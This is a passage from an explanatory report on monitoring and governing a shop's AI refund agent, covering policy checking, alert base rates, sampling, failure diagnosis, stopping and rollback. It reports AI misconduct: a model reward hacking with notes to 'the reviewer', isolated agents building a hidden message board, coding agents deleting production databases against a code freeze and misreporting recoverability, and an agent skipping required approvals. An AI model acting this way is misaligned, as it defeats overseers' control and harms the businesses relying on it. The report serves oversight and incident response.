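| Eight, sabotage tasks | 45,000 to 50,000 | 240,000 |
| Seven, customer-service tasks | 13,300 to 13,700 | 29,700 |

The ledger starts to save tokens at the second policy. The shop should expect roughly the saving in the last row, about half, because its chats are much closer to the short customer-service tasks. There may be no saving if it can check all its policies in one call, because the researchers found similar accuracy and cost for both methods when they bundled ten policies together.

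Ledgers failed where the writer had left out the evidence. On computer-use tasks, where much of the evidence was in long files and command outputs, ledgers had an AUC of 0.770, compared with 0.896 for rereading. Ledgers also confused the reader when both the user and the agent could act and the writer had not recorded who did what. They also did worse than rereading on two policies about what messages said and whether the user had asked for an action.

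This last failure limits their use for the refund agent. The rule against promising unapproved refunds is about the wording of messages, so the reviewing model should read the chat itself. For the approval rule, an ordinary program is better than either, because the log already contains every order number and amount. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a simple script did best on rules about single actions when the log recorded each call's arguments, but did about as well as guessing on customer-service rules that combined several facts. The ledger is most useful between these cases, for instance when an incident leads to a new rule that nobody has yet written a program to check.

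The shop still has to keep the original trajectories, because any fact left out of the ledger will be missing from every later check. The researchers did not test agents that try to hide evidence from the ledger's writer. They want a person to read the original trajectory before any decision with serious consequences.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose the shop's agent takes 100,000 actions in a quarter, and 100 of them break the policy. A checker detects 95 percent of violations and raises a false alarm on only 1 percent of permitted actions. This sounds excellent, but the permitted actions outnumber the violations by 999 to 1:

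true alerts = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alerts = 0.01 × 99,900 = 999

Of the 1,094 alerts, 95 (8.7 percent) are real. At five minutes per alert, a reviewer would spend 91 hours checking them, including 83 hours on false alarms. Improving the detection rate would help little, because even perfect detection would find only five more violations. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would leave about 100 false alerts, so roughly half of all alerts would be real.

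The false-alarm rate is therefore the number to ask a vendor about, and measuring it takes a large test. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports a monitor that raised no alarms on 50 harmless conversations in each case study. By the formula for clean test runs, 50 clean results are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 5.8 percent, or around 5,800 false alarms in 100,000 harmless conversations.

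AI companies face the same problem at a much larger scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gathers figures that the companies have published about monitoring their internal agents. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. After automatic filtering, people read about 50 of them, so a violation that the filters discard will probably never reach a person.

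### Which actions to check

A program can check every action against an exact rule, such as the approval rule, with very little computation. If the log is complete and the rule is correct, this gives the shop a full count of violations of that rule without sampling. Rules that need judgement do require sampling, because people can read only a small share of the log and a model's verdicts contain errors.

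Running an error-prone checker on everything does not produce a usable rate. The 1,094 alerts would suggest that 1.09 percent of actions break the policy, eleven times the true figure. If the shop knew the checker's error rates exactly, it could correct for them:

true rate = (alert rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (1.094% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%) = 0.1%

But when violations are rare, the corrected estimate is extremely sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the shop assumed a rate of 1.05 percent instead of 1 percent, it would estimate 47 violations instead of 100. At 1.1 percent, the estimate would be negative.

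Random sampling avoids this, provided that careful people judge the sampled actions. Suppose the reviewers have time for 1,094 actions, as many as there were alerts, and choose them at random. They should expect to find one violation, with a one-in-three chance of finding none. If they find one, the whole log could contain anywhere from 2 to about 500. The estimate is unbiased but imprecise, and the reviewers miss nearly all the violations.

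The reviewers can instead focus on the riskier actions. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) uses fixed rules to choose which actions a language model should examine, because examining all of them would cost too much. If the shop's reviewers spend their time on the 1,094 alerts, they find 95 violations, compared with about one in the random sample. But they can't calculate an overall violation rate from this review, because it leaves out the 98,906 actions that raised no alert.

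Reviewers can sample risky actions more heavily and still estimate the total number of violations, as long as every action has some chance of selection and the shop records that chance. If they examine half of all refunds above 200 dollars and one in 100 of the other actions, each violation they find counts as 2 among the large refunds and as 100 among the other actions. Six violations among the large refunds and one among the other actions would give an estimate of 6 × 2 + 1 × 100 = 112. This estimate is rough because 100 of the 112 come from a single observed violation.

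| Method | Violations found, on average | Supports an estimate of the overall rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule on every action | All violations of that rule | Yes, by direct count |
| Error-prone checker on every action, alerts unreviewed | 95, mixed with 999 false alerts | Only with very precise error rates |
| Random sample of 1,094 actions | 1 | Yes, but a wide one |
| Review of all 1,094 alerts | 95 | No |
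| Review of all alerts and 1,000 random actions without an alert | 95 | Yes |

The last method seems best for the shop, although it nearly doubles the work. If the 1,000 extra actions are all clean, the shop can be 95 percent confident that violations make up less than 0.3 percent of the actions without an alert. That means at most 296 more violations, for a total between 95 and 391. The shop also learns whether its checker misses some kinds of violations, which it can't learn from the alerts.

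Similar evidence comes from public administration. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in the main US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60 percent of the detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reached it when staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases.

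The shop has to randomly sample whatever unit the rule applies to. Reviewers who sample individual refunds will never recognise two 150-dollar refunds on one order as a violation, however many refunds they read. To check that rule, they have to sample orders and look at everything the agent did on each.

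## What should happen when the logs and the policy disagree?

Reviewers have to find the cause of a mismatch before anyone can fix it, because different faults can leave the same log entry. Suppose the shop finds a 350-dollar refund with no approval in the log. The agent may have ignored its instructions, a programmer may have coded the limit wrongly, or the head of customer service may have given an approval that was never logged. A stricter prompt might help in the first case but would not help in the other two.

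### Seven causes of a mismatch

| Cause | Telltale evidence | Owner | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log is wrong or incomplete | The payment service or approval system has a different record of the same event | Whoever runs the logging | Repair the logging and recheck the period it affected |
| The running configuration differs from the baseline | The fingerprint has changed, or a live probe gives a different result than it did at launch | The team that releases the agent | Restore the baseline, and find out who was able to change it |
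| Somebody translated the policy wrongly into rules | The configuration matches the baseline, but the rule permits a case that the policy forbids | The rule's programmer, with the person who signed the policy | Correct the rule wherever it occurs, and probe it again |
| The action took a route that no control covered | Money left under the agent's key, but the refund tool logged no decision | Whoever manages keys and network access | Close the route |
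| A required approval existed only on paper | An approval is on record, but a script gave it, or a person gave it too fast to have read the request | The approver's manager | Cut the number of requests, and mix in some that the approver ought to refuse |
| The agent exceeded an instruction that nothing enforced | The prompt forbids the action, and no program checks for it | The agent's developers | Add a control, or have the accountable person accept the risk in writing |
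| The policy itself was wrong | The policy forbids something the shop wants, or permits something harmful | The person who signed the policy | Approve a new version |

It makes sense to check the causes in this order because each check relies on the ones before it. If the log is wrong, there may be no violation to explain. If the running configuration differs from the baseline, the baseline's rules won't show why the payment went through. The policy comes last because it is so easy to blame, since anyone can make a mismatch disappear by editing a sentence in it.

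Missing log entries don't always mean tampering, since organisations also delete old entries on schedule. Quadri's governance software, KYA, distinguishes the two when it checks a hash chain. It reports altered content and broken links as tampering. If the oldest surviving entry refers to one that a scheduled deletion removed, it reports a "clean cut". The shop should also log each scheduled deletion somewhere else, so that nobody can remove the oldest entries and claim the deletion was scheduled.

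### One unapproved refund, diagnosed in order

On 6 October the payment service refunds 350 dollars for a broken coffee grinder. The next morning's reconciliation pairs the payment with a logged refund call, but the amount field in that call is empty. The approval system has no approval for the order, yet the program that checks the approval rule has already passed the refund.

The reviewer first checks whether the log is accurate. The empty field could be a logging fault, so she retrieves the request that the payment service received. That request has no amount either, and according to the service's documentation, it treats a missing amount as a request to refund the whole order. She also searches the approval system directly, in case an approval existed but never reached the log. She finds none and concludes that the log is accurate.

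Next she checks the configuration and finds no sign of drift. The log entry contains the fingerprint of the approved baseline, and the running refund tool still rejects a 201-dollar call, as it did before launch.

Then she uses a 350-dollar test order to send the tool a call with an empty amount, and the tool pays. Its code counts the empty amount as zero, adds it to the order's earlier refunds, and asks for an approval only if the total exceeds 200 dollars. The policy covers refunds above 200 dollars, but the rule catches them only when the call states an amount. The checking program contains the same mistake, because the same programmer wrote the program and the rule from the same reading of the policy. This translation error was in the baseline from the start, and the pre-launch probes missed it because they all stated an amount.

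She still goes through the remaining causes, because one refund can have several. The call went through the refund tool, which logged a decision, so the agent did not use an uncovered route. Nobody neglected an approval, because the software never asked for one. But the prompt told the agent to request approval for refunds above 200 dollars, and the agent didn't follow that instruction, which nothing enforced for calls like this one.

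The payment therefore had two causes, and the shop should record the translation error as the main one, because correcting the rule would have stopped the payment whatever the model did. A clearer prompt would only have made the call less likely.

The head of customer service says she would have approved the refund. The grinder was broken and the shop owed the customer the money. This affects how serious the case is, but it doesn't make the policy wrong. The policy required a person to decide on the refund before the money was sent, and nobody did.

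### Detecting drift, and what KYA leaves out

The fingerprint matched for the grinder. When a fingerprint doesn't match, the reviewer needs to know what changed and when. KYA (May 2026) automates this part of the review.

The software computes one fingerprint from a fixed list of fields in the agent's definition. These include the prompt, the model, the permitted and forbidden tools, the access level, the roles a user needs, the form of human oversight and the other agents it may delegate to. Quadri counts 18 of these "policy-bearing" fields, though the paper lists 19. The list excludes counters and timestamps, so the fingerprint doesn't change from run to run.

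If a later fingerprint differs from the approved one, the program looks up the approved definition, lists the fields that changed, logs the change and sends the difference to a person for review. In Quadri's illustration, the fingerprint stays the same for 17 days and changes on day 18, after somebody edits the prompt without a review.

KYA also keeps every version of the definition in an append-only history. Each version has two timestamps, one from the system that reported the change and one from the database that stored it. A large gap between them may be due to a slow connection, a wrong clock or a backdated change. When an operator restores an older version, the software adds a copy of it as a new version, so a reviewer can still tell which definition was in force on 6 October even if somebody has quietly restored the approved one since.

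The third part of the method compares the form of human oversight declared in an agent's definition with the form that actually took place. KYA records both for each run. Quadri's example is an agent with declared "hybrid" oversight that runs without a person 90 percent of the time. Quadri treats this mismatch as a regulatory problem under the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

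The comparison is useful, but an overall percentage can mislead. Most of the shop's refunds are below 200 dollars, so its agent could properly work alone in 90 percent of runs or more. The shop should look only at refunds that need an approval and count how many had one before the money left. Even then, a recorded approval is weak evidence that the person thought about the request. If 30 of last month's 50 approvals came within two seconds of the request, the approver can't have read those 30 requests.

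KYA's list has no fields for credentials, network access, spending limits or logging, which are four of the eight items in the shop's control configuration. If somebody raised the refund tool's limit from $200 to $2,000 in its settings file, KYA's fingerprint would stay the same. The shop would need to add the four items to KYA's list or rely on its own fingerprint of all eight.

Quadri names three more kinds of change that the detector can't catch. The model's provider may change how the model behaves, a tool may start to return different data, or someone may alter the documents an agent searches. In each case, the agent's behaviour changes but its definition stays the same.

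The shop could watch for such changes by running the same 100 test requests every week on a copy of its systems. If the agent normally gets about three wrong but one week gets 12 wrong with the same fingerprint, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that many errors less than once in 10,000 weeks. The shop wouldn't know which of the three changes had occurred, but it would know to ask its provider.

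### The order of work

By the time the reviewer classifies the grinder refund, the shop should already have secured the evidence and prevented further losses.

The shop should preserve the evidence first, because ordinary repairs destroy it. Restarting the refund tool, for example, erases the limits the program held in memory, and nobody can then establish whether they matched the settings file. The shop should copy the log entries, the settings, the running program's values and the records of the payment and approval systems to storage that neither the agent nor its developers can alter. It should also suspend scheduled deletion. It should take particular care to save the trajectory, because a new run may not reproduce it.

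The shop then contains the problem if harm may continue. For the grinder, it can hold every refund call without a stated amount until a person has reviewed it. It should do this before anyone has confirmed the violation, even though most alerts may be false. Holding a few refunds for an afternoon does little harm, while a fraudster who has discovered the empty field could use it many times in those hours. If the shop is losing money every minute, containment has to come before the copying, and the shop should choose a method that leaves the evidence intact, such as withdrawing a payment key rather than deleting the machine that the agent runs on.

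Next, the reviewer confirms that the violation happened, using at least one record that the agent's software did not write. Then she classifies it by cause.

Once she knows the cause, she can run a look-back review, a search of past logs for earlier cases of the same fault. It should reach back to the day the fault entered the system, which may be long before anybody noticed it. The shop began to reconcile its payments daily only this month, but the faulty refund tool has been in use for eight weeks. In that time the agent made 4,200 refund calls, of which 130 had no amount. Of these, 106 were for orders of 200 dollars or less and needed no approval. The agent followed its instructions and got approval for 19 of the remaining 24, but five refunds that needed approval didn't have it, including the one for the grinder.

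The agent asked for approval in 19 of 24 cases even though no program forced it to. The missing control therefore rarely made a visible difference, and the fault stayed hidden.

The reviewer should run a second search that doesn't depend on her diagnosis. She takes the payment service's list of all refunds under the agent's key, adds them up by order, and looks for totals above 200 dollars without a valid approval. If this search returns only the same five refunds, her diagnosis covers every such case in the records. If it also returns a refund with a stated amount, the shop has another fault.

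A look-back can fail by leaving out records, as Anthropic's July search did. The reviewer should therefore list every store of logs before she starts and note any period for which logs no longer exist. She should also check that the search finds the grinder refund, since a search that misses the known case will probably miss others. Agents copied from this one may have the same fault. KYA records which agent each definition came from, which makes the copies easier to find.

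Finally, someone with the authority to close the case records the decision. The record should contain the cause, the evidence for it, the number of earlier cases, the repair, and the result of a new probe (here, a call with an empty amount). It should also name anything the reviewers couldn't establish. If they dismiss an alert as false, they should also record why, so that someone else can later check whether they were right.

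### Finding the step where a run went wrong

The grinder refund was easy to trace because a single call moved the money. In a longer run, the mistake may come many steps before any visible effect. Huo and colleagues point out that a conventional program typically stops with an error where it fails, but an agent can continue to a wrong result without showing an error. Researchers call the search for the responsible step "failure attribution."

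People are slow at finding where a failed run went wrong. For *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), annotators read 170 failed runs, marked every failure, and picked the first one the agent never recovered from. This took 20 to 24 minutes per run on average, and 62.5 hours in total.

Early methods for automatically attributing failures had low accuracy. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents in a benchmark called Who&When. Their best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of runs but the exact step in only 14.2 percent.

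Newer models do much better on the same benchmark. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82 percent of the longer runs and the right step in 36 percent. The shop has only one agent, so only the figure for steps is relevant to it. The percentages for the longer runs are all consistent with a test set of just 28 runs. If that is the size, the best and worst of the five models differ by four runs.

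The same study suggests that models' internal activations contain more information about the faulty step than their answers do. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of small open models. For one of them, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the step in 48 percent of short runs, while the best way of asking the model found it in 14 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, because it was trained on labelled failures. The classifier also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model doesn't have.

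AgentRx derives checks from the written policy, the tool descriptions and the run so far, then applies them at each step. A language model then uses the list of violations and the run to pick the step where the run went wrong. On 39 failed runs by a retail agent with a written policy, the closest match to the shop's case, this raised the share of runs where the model picked the exact step from 29.9 to 42.7 percent.

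In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trace how information moved through a failed run. Their software maps which steps used the results of earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, follows their sources and effects, and uses a model to judge which correction would have turned the failure into a success. In one example, an agent retrieves a correct table of films at step 12, another misses an entry in it at step 16, and the wrong total appears at step 19. The software correctly identifies step 16 as the source of the error.

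| Runs | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, as first published in 2025 | Best method of Zhang and colleagues | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short runs (9 steps on average) | Recent models, asked directly | 43–52% |
| Who&When, long runs (29 steps on average) | Recent models, asked directly | 25–39% |
| Who&When, all 184 runs | AgentRx, as tested by Deng and colleagues | 36–40% |
| Who&When, all 184 runs | DeFA | 49–53% |
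| 39 retail runs with a written policy | AgentRx | 42.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 runs with planted errors | DeFA | 76–80% |

The last row is probably too optimistic for real failures. Planted errors seem easier to find, since a model given the whole run located 68 to 72 percent of them. DeFA's lead on the original benchmark also depends on how precise the answer has to be. DeFA came within three steps of the correct one in 69 to 72 percent of runs, and giving a model the whole run did so in 61 to 73 percent. A reviewer who reads the surrounding steps anyway would gain little from DeFA.

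It can be unclear where a run went wrong, even to the people labeling it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes labels for individual steps as costly and often ambiguous. For *ReCast* (2026), researchers had three AI models label 1,496 failed runs. All the valid answers agreed on 766 runs, two out of three agreed on another 346, and people decided the remaining 384. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that some runs contain several plausible failure points, and that many of one model's answers named a later step in the same chain of errors. In one run studied by Barke and colleagues, an agent wrongly treated a file as downloaded, but their tool identified a much later safety block as the failure.

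The kind of error matters more to the shop than the step where it happened, because who should fix it and how depend on the kind. Tools are worse at identifying the kind than the step. DeFA chose the right category of error in only 34 to 41 percent of the runs with planted errors, and AgentRx did so in 47 percent of the retail runs. Their categories also describe what the agent did, such as misreading a tool's output or inventing a fact. None of AgentRx's nine categories covers a changed configuration or a badly written policy.

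All of these tests use runs where the agent failed its task. The grinder refund succeeded, as far as the customer could tell, so it is hard to know how well the tools would handle it. The shop can use the tools to suggest where a reviewer should start reading, but a person should decide the cause.

### When the policy itself is wrong

If the shop rewrites its policy to match what the agent already does, comparing the policy with the logs can no longer reveal a fault. After the look-back, for example, the shop could make all five violations disappear without repairing the refund tool, by changing the policy to say that full refunds need no approval. The person who signed the 200-dollar limit accepted a particular risk. If a developer removes the limit to close a case, the shop takes on a larger risk that no accountable person has accepted.

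Quadri builds a similar restraint into KYA. After a serious incident, the software may propose new weights for its risk scores, but they take effect only if a person approves them. Quadri is concerned that automatic changes would let a single false alarm weaken the rules unnoticed. Individual customers can make the default weights stricter, but only the platform's administrators can lower them.

The shop could adopt the same asymmetry. Its developers could tighten a control immediately, as they did when they held refund calls that had no amount, and get approval afterwards, but they would need approval before loosening one. Tightening also makes honest customers wait longer, so an emergency restriction shouldn't become permanent just because nobody reviewed it.

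Sometimes the shop should widen the policy. Suppose that over the past year the head of customer service received 240 requests for refunds between 200 and 400 dollars and approved every one. By the formula for clean test runs, the share of such requests that she would refuse is probably below 1.2 percent. Delaying 240 customers to catch perhaps two or three bad refunds may not be worthwhile, and a 400-dollar limit could be better. But the figure is meaningful only if she read the requests. If she approved each one within seconds, the approvals are evidence that the control wasn't working. Before raising the limit, the shop should send her a few requests that she ought to refuse and check whether she refuses them.

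A policy can also be too loose, which is harder to notice. Suppose a customer claims 150 dollars for a broken item every week, each time on a new order. Every refund is within the limit, so the logs match the policy while the shop loses money. Conformance checking can't find this, because it uses the policy as its standard. The shop has to learn about it from complaints, losses or the staff who read the chats, and each look-back is a good time to ask those staff.

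*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes a correctly specified policy. None of the papers studied what happens when someone makes a mistake in writing the policy.

If the accountable person widens the policy, the shop issues a new dated version, changes the rules to match, and repeats the affected probes and tests. For a 400-dollar limit, a reviewer would send calls for 400 and 401 dollars, and one with an empty amount. The new version applies only from its date, so the five refunds remain in the record as violations of the 200-dollar limit that was in force when the agent paid them.

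## When should an agent be stopped or rolled back?

The shop usually has to act before it knows why a violation happened. It can respond in five ways, which differ in speed and in what they leave unsolved. The times below are rough estimates for a small company.

| Response | Speed | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one permission | Minutes, if each tool has its own key | Further harm through that tool | The fault itself, and all other actions |
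| Require approval for every action | Minutes to hours, since somebody has to be free to approve | Harmful actions that an attentive approver recognises | The fault, slower service and a busy approver |
| Stop the agent | Seconds to give the command, sometimes longer to take effect | New actions by this agent | The fault, waiting customers, and other agents that have used its output |
| Restore an earlier configuration or model | Minutes to a day, including new probes | Faults that arrived after that version | Faults that the earlier version shares, and everything the agent has already done |
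| Repair past actions | Days to weeks | Some of the damage | The fault, and anything that nobody can take back |

Requiring approval for everything interrupts a lot of ordinary work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) replayed recorded test runs of an agent under a policy that asks a person before any action that can't simply be undone. Of 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval.

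### Why a stop may not stop everything

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compares narrow and broad stops in a smart-home service with several agents. A planning agent issued a corrupted schedule, and an assistant that read it began sending wrong commands to a desk lamp. An automation agent that controlled two other devices never read the schedule.

When the researchers blocked the planner's output 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, 13 wrong lamp commands per run still went out, as many as with no response at all. Blocking every device command prevented the wrong ones but also stopped the automation agent's 10 correct commands. Withdrawing only the assistant's permission to control the lamp worked best. It prevented all the wrong commands and kept the 10 correct ones, but the assistant still gave about 33 answers per run based on the bad schedule. Airlock, the researchers'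 own system, finds such targeted stops by recording which agent read what.

An agent can keep acting after it is told to stop. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used software frameworks for building agents. In all six, at least one kind of action could still complete after the operator had seen the run cancelled. Five of the frameworks can pause an agent for approval before it acts, and in all five, another action from the same step could go through during the pause. Real models triggered this flaw in 215 of 1,200 runs on tasks written to make it possible. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the flaw did not appear.

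The shop should therefore be able to stop its agent from outside the agent's software, by withdrawing the payment key at the payment service. Someone should then check the payment service's log for refunds issued after the stop. Khan's repair also works from outside, through a separate program that must approve every action before it takes effect, but it protects only actions that go through that program.

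### When an earlier version helps

Restoring an old version helps if a recent change caused the fault. If somebody edited the prompt last Tuesday and wrong refunds began on Wednesday, Monday's version is probably sound. In the coffee grinder case, restoring an old version would not help, because the refund tool had treated an empty amount as zero since launch.

Rolling back an agent can even do harm. Suppose the shop repairs the refund tool in October, then returns to the September version in November because of an unrelated problem with the prompt. This brings back the refund tool's old fault. The shop should keep a list of known faults with each stored version and repeat the probes after restoring one.

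The right response depends on the cause. If money left by a route that no control covered, or the agent ignored an instruction that nothing enforced, the quickest protection is to remove the agent's permission for that action. Returning to the earlier model may also help if the agent began ignoring the instruction after a model change. If an approver has been approving requests without reading them, requiring approval for every action makes the problem worse. Restoring earlier software won't correct a wrong policy. If the log is unreliable, the shop can limit the agent to actions that another system records until someone repairs the logging.

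In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back a model, Mythos Preview, during reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well. The company had seen signs that the model was earning rewards without doing the tasks properly. The model addressed notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from before it had learned this behaviour, and lost three days of training.

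Going back to the earlier checkpoint would not have been enough on its own, since the same training could have taught the model the same habits again. Anthropic also changed the training tasks. We can learn little from this case about rollback in real use, where an agent has customers and a history of payments. Returning to an earlier model would change the agent's future behaviour but would not reverse refunds it had already made.

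In OpenAI's July incident, stopping the agents and cleaning up fixed the problem only briefly. Zhan and colleagues recount that agents meant to be isolated from one another had turned a shared software repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board, presumably because the conditions that had allowed the first one were still there.

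### Comparing the harm with the cost of acting

For ordinary losses, the shop can decide by comparing two amounts of money. It should act if the expected harm until diagnosis exceeds the cost of the response over the same period:

expected harm = harmful actions per day × loss per action × days until diagnosis

On the morning of 7 October, the reviewer knows of one unapproved refund, the 350 dollars for the grinder, in the six days since the shop began to reconcile its payments. She expects to need three days to find and repair the fault. For this calculation, she counts the whole refund as a loss, although this customer was owed the money:

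1/6 × 350 × 3 = 175 dollars

The agent makes about 75 refund calls a day, about two of which lack an amount. If an employee paid 30 dollars an hour takes two minutes to check a call, each check costs 1 dollar. Handling a refund without the agent takes ten minutes and costs 5 dollars.

One event in six days is too little data to estimate a rate reliably, so the reviewer repeats the calculation with the 95 percent upper confidence bound, which is 4.74 such refunds in six days. If the true average were higher than that, the shop would see one or none less than 5 percent of the time. At the upper bound, the expected harm is 4.74/6 × 350 × 3, or about 830 dollars.

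| Response for three days | Cost | Justified at 175 dollars of expected harm? | Justified at 830 dollars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold refund calls without an amount | $7 | Yes | Yes |
| Require approval for every refund | $225 | No | Yes |
| Stop the agent and handle refunds by hand | $1,125 | No | No |

Holding the calls without an amount is clearly good value, but it works only if the missing amount caused the violation. Until the reviewer has confirmed that, it seems sensible to use the upper bound and also require approval for every refund. If this proves unnecessary, the shop will have wasted 225 dollars.

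She then searches the past 56 days and finds five unapproved refunds. If the repair still needs three days, the expected harm is about 94 dollars, with an upper bound of about 197 dollars. Both are below 225 dollars, so the shop can drop the general approval requirement and keep the narrow hold.

The calculation holds only if the future resembles the past, and a fraudster could change that suddenly. If the reviewer estimates a 5 percent chance that a fraudster has discovered the empty field and will use it for 20 refunds a day, the expected harm rises by 0.05 × 20 × 350 × 3, or 1,050 dollars. The total, including the original 175 dollars, is then 1,225 dollars, slightly more than the cost of stopping the agent. But an attentive approver would prevent the same losses for 225 dollars. When several responses pass the test, the shop should choose the one with the lowest total of cost and remaining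 harm.

### When suspicion is enough

For severe harm, the shop can't wait for a reliable rate. Suppose an alert suggests that the agent is showing customers other people's orders, and the shop puts the loss from a large leak at 200,000 dollars. Stopping the agent for three days still costs 1,125 dollars. The shop should stop it if the chance of a leak is higher than the cost divided by the loss:

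1,125 ÷ 200,000 = 0.56 percent, or about one in 180

The case for stopping an agent without waiting for better evidence is stronger when the harm can't be undone. If the shop waits for better evidence about a mistaken refund, it can still ask for the money back or make up the difference. But it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address once strangers have read it.

The opposing argument is that a shop that stops its agent at a one-in-180 chance will be wrong nearly every time. The checker in the earlier example, which was right in 8.7 percent of its alerts, would raise about 12 alerts a day, and an agent that stopped for each would hardly ever run. Customers would wait, and staff would learn to dismiss the alerts.

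Some evidence suggests that people dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some of its monitors' flags on training tasks as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. It doesn't say why, though frequent false alarms are a plausible reason. Zhan and colleagues report that OpenAI's monitoring also flagged the agents' first message board, but its significance wasn't apparent and the run continued.

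A less disruptive response resolves much of this conflict, because it can be justified even when the problem is less likely to be real. If the shop suspects leaks, it could limit the order-reading tool to the signed-in customer's orders, which would cause little disruption if the alarm is false. It can then stop the agent completely only when an alert comes from an exact rule or a second, independent record supports it.

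### Releasing a new version to a few customers

An organisation can also limit the damage in advance by giving a new version to a small share of its customers, say 5 percent, while the approved version serves the rest. A serious fault at this stage reaches only that small group. If all goes well, the organisation raises the share in stages. Rolling back is fast because the approved version is still running, and the software only has to send everyone to it.

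The shop should assign each customer to a version at random and keep them on it. If it assigned each chat separately, two refunds on one order could go through different versions, and neither version's results would contain the whole case.

A program can end the trial automatically when errors reach a threshold, which the shop should set before the trial starts. One confirmed disclosure of another customer's data should be enough to end it, but more common errors need a higher threshold. For example, if the payment service rejects 2 percent of the approved version's refund calls, an equally good new version would have about one rejection in a trial of 50 calls. A threshold of four rejections would stop that version in about 2 percent of such trials, and would stop a bad version with a 10 percent rejection rate in 75 percent. Lowering the threshold to three would raise these figures to 8 and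 89 percent.

A small trial will usually miss rare violations. The grinder fault led to five unapproved refunds in 4,200 calls, or one in 840. With 5 percent of its customers in the trial, the shop would need about two weeks to collect 50 refund calls, and the chance that at least one of them would end in an unapproved refund is about 6 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the shop would need roughly 2,500 calls, which would take 22 months.

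### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, with no control to enforce it.

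The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that it had worked. According to The Stack, Replit's guide already described a rollback that included database changes. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) quotes a Replit spokesperson who said that the agent had hallucinated and that the company now makes it search the documentation. Replit's chief executive also announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

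Lemkin nearly lost recoverable data because he relied on the agent to tell him whether he could recover it. After an incident, people should find out whether data is recoverable by checking the documentation, asking the provider's staff, or trying the recovery on a copy.

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted a company's production database before anyone could have intervened. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to the hosting company, Railway.

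In Railway's published explanation, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent had found a key on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but no way to undo one that a program requested directly.

According to ACS, Australia's professional association for computing, PocketOS founder Jer Crane said the latest backups were in the same storage volume as the database, and the newest backup elsewhere was three months old. Railway later recovered the database. It says the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that requests from programs now get the 48-hour delay too. Railway has an interest in presenting the problem as solved, but it confirms the main points, that the key was too powerful and the deletion had no undo.

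Those nine seconds were too short for any alarm to help, but a narrower key or the delay would have helped. The recovery also came too late for some of the rental companies' customers, who arrived to collect cars while staff couldn't find their bookings.

### Repairing what the agent has done

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own state, such as its context and the information it has gathered, from the changes it has made to the outside world. Restoring only the agent's own state can lead it to repeat an action. If the shop rolls a run back to just before a refund, the agent has no record of the refund and may issue it again. Khan saw this kind of repetition when paused runs resumed, in two of the five frameworks tested for it. A call number prevents a second refund if the payment service refuses any number it has already processed.

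To reverse an outside effect, the shop needs a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets an earlier one. Garcia-Molina and Salem described the best-known method, the saga, in 1987, and *POLAR* (2026) traces recent work on agents back to it. In a saga, developers divide a long task into steps and define a compensating action for each. If a later step fails, the software runs these actions in reverse order. For example, if an agent refunds 120 dollars to the wrong customer and then promises that customer a voucher, the shop first withdraws the promise and then asks for the money back. The customer may refuse to return the money, and will already have read the promise.

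Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by how reversible they are. The examples come from a shop like the one described in this report.

| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The agent reads an order | Act alone |
| Restorable | It edits an internal note that nobody has read, and the old text is saved | Act, then notify someone |
| Compensable | It refunds the wrong order, and the shop can make good the error at a known cost | Ask first, or stay within an approved budget |
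| Hard to recover | It locks a staff account, and an administrator has to restore access | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | It shows one customer another's address | Never act alone |

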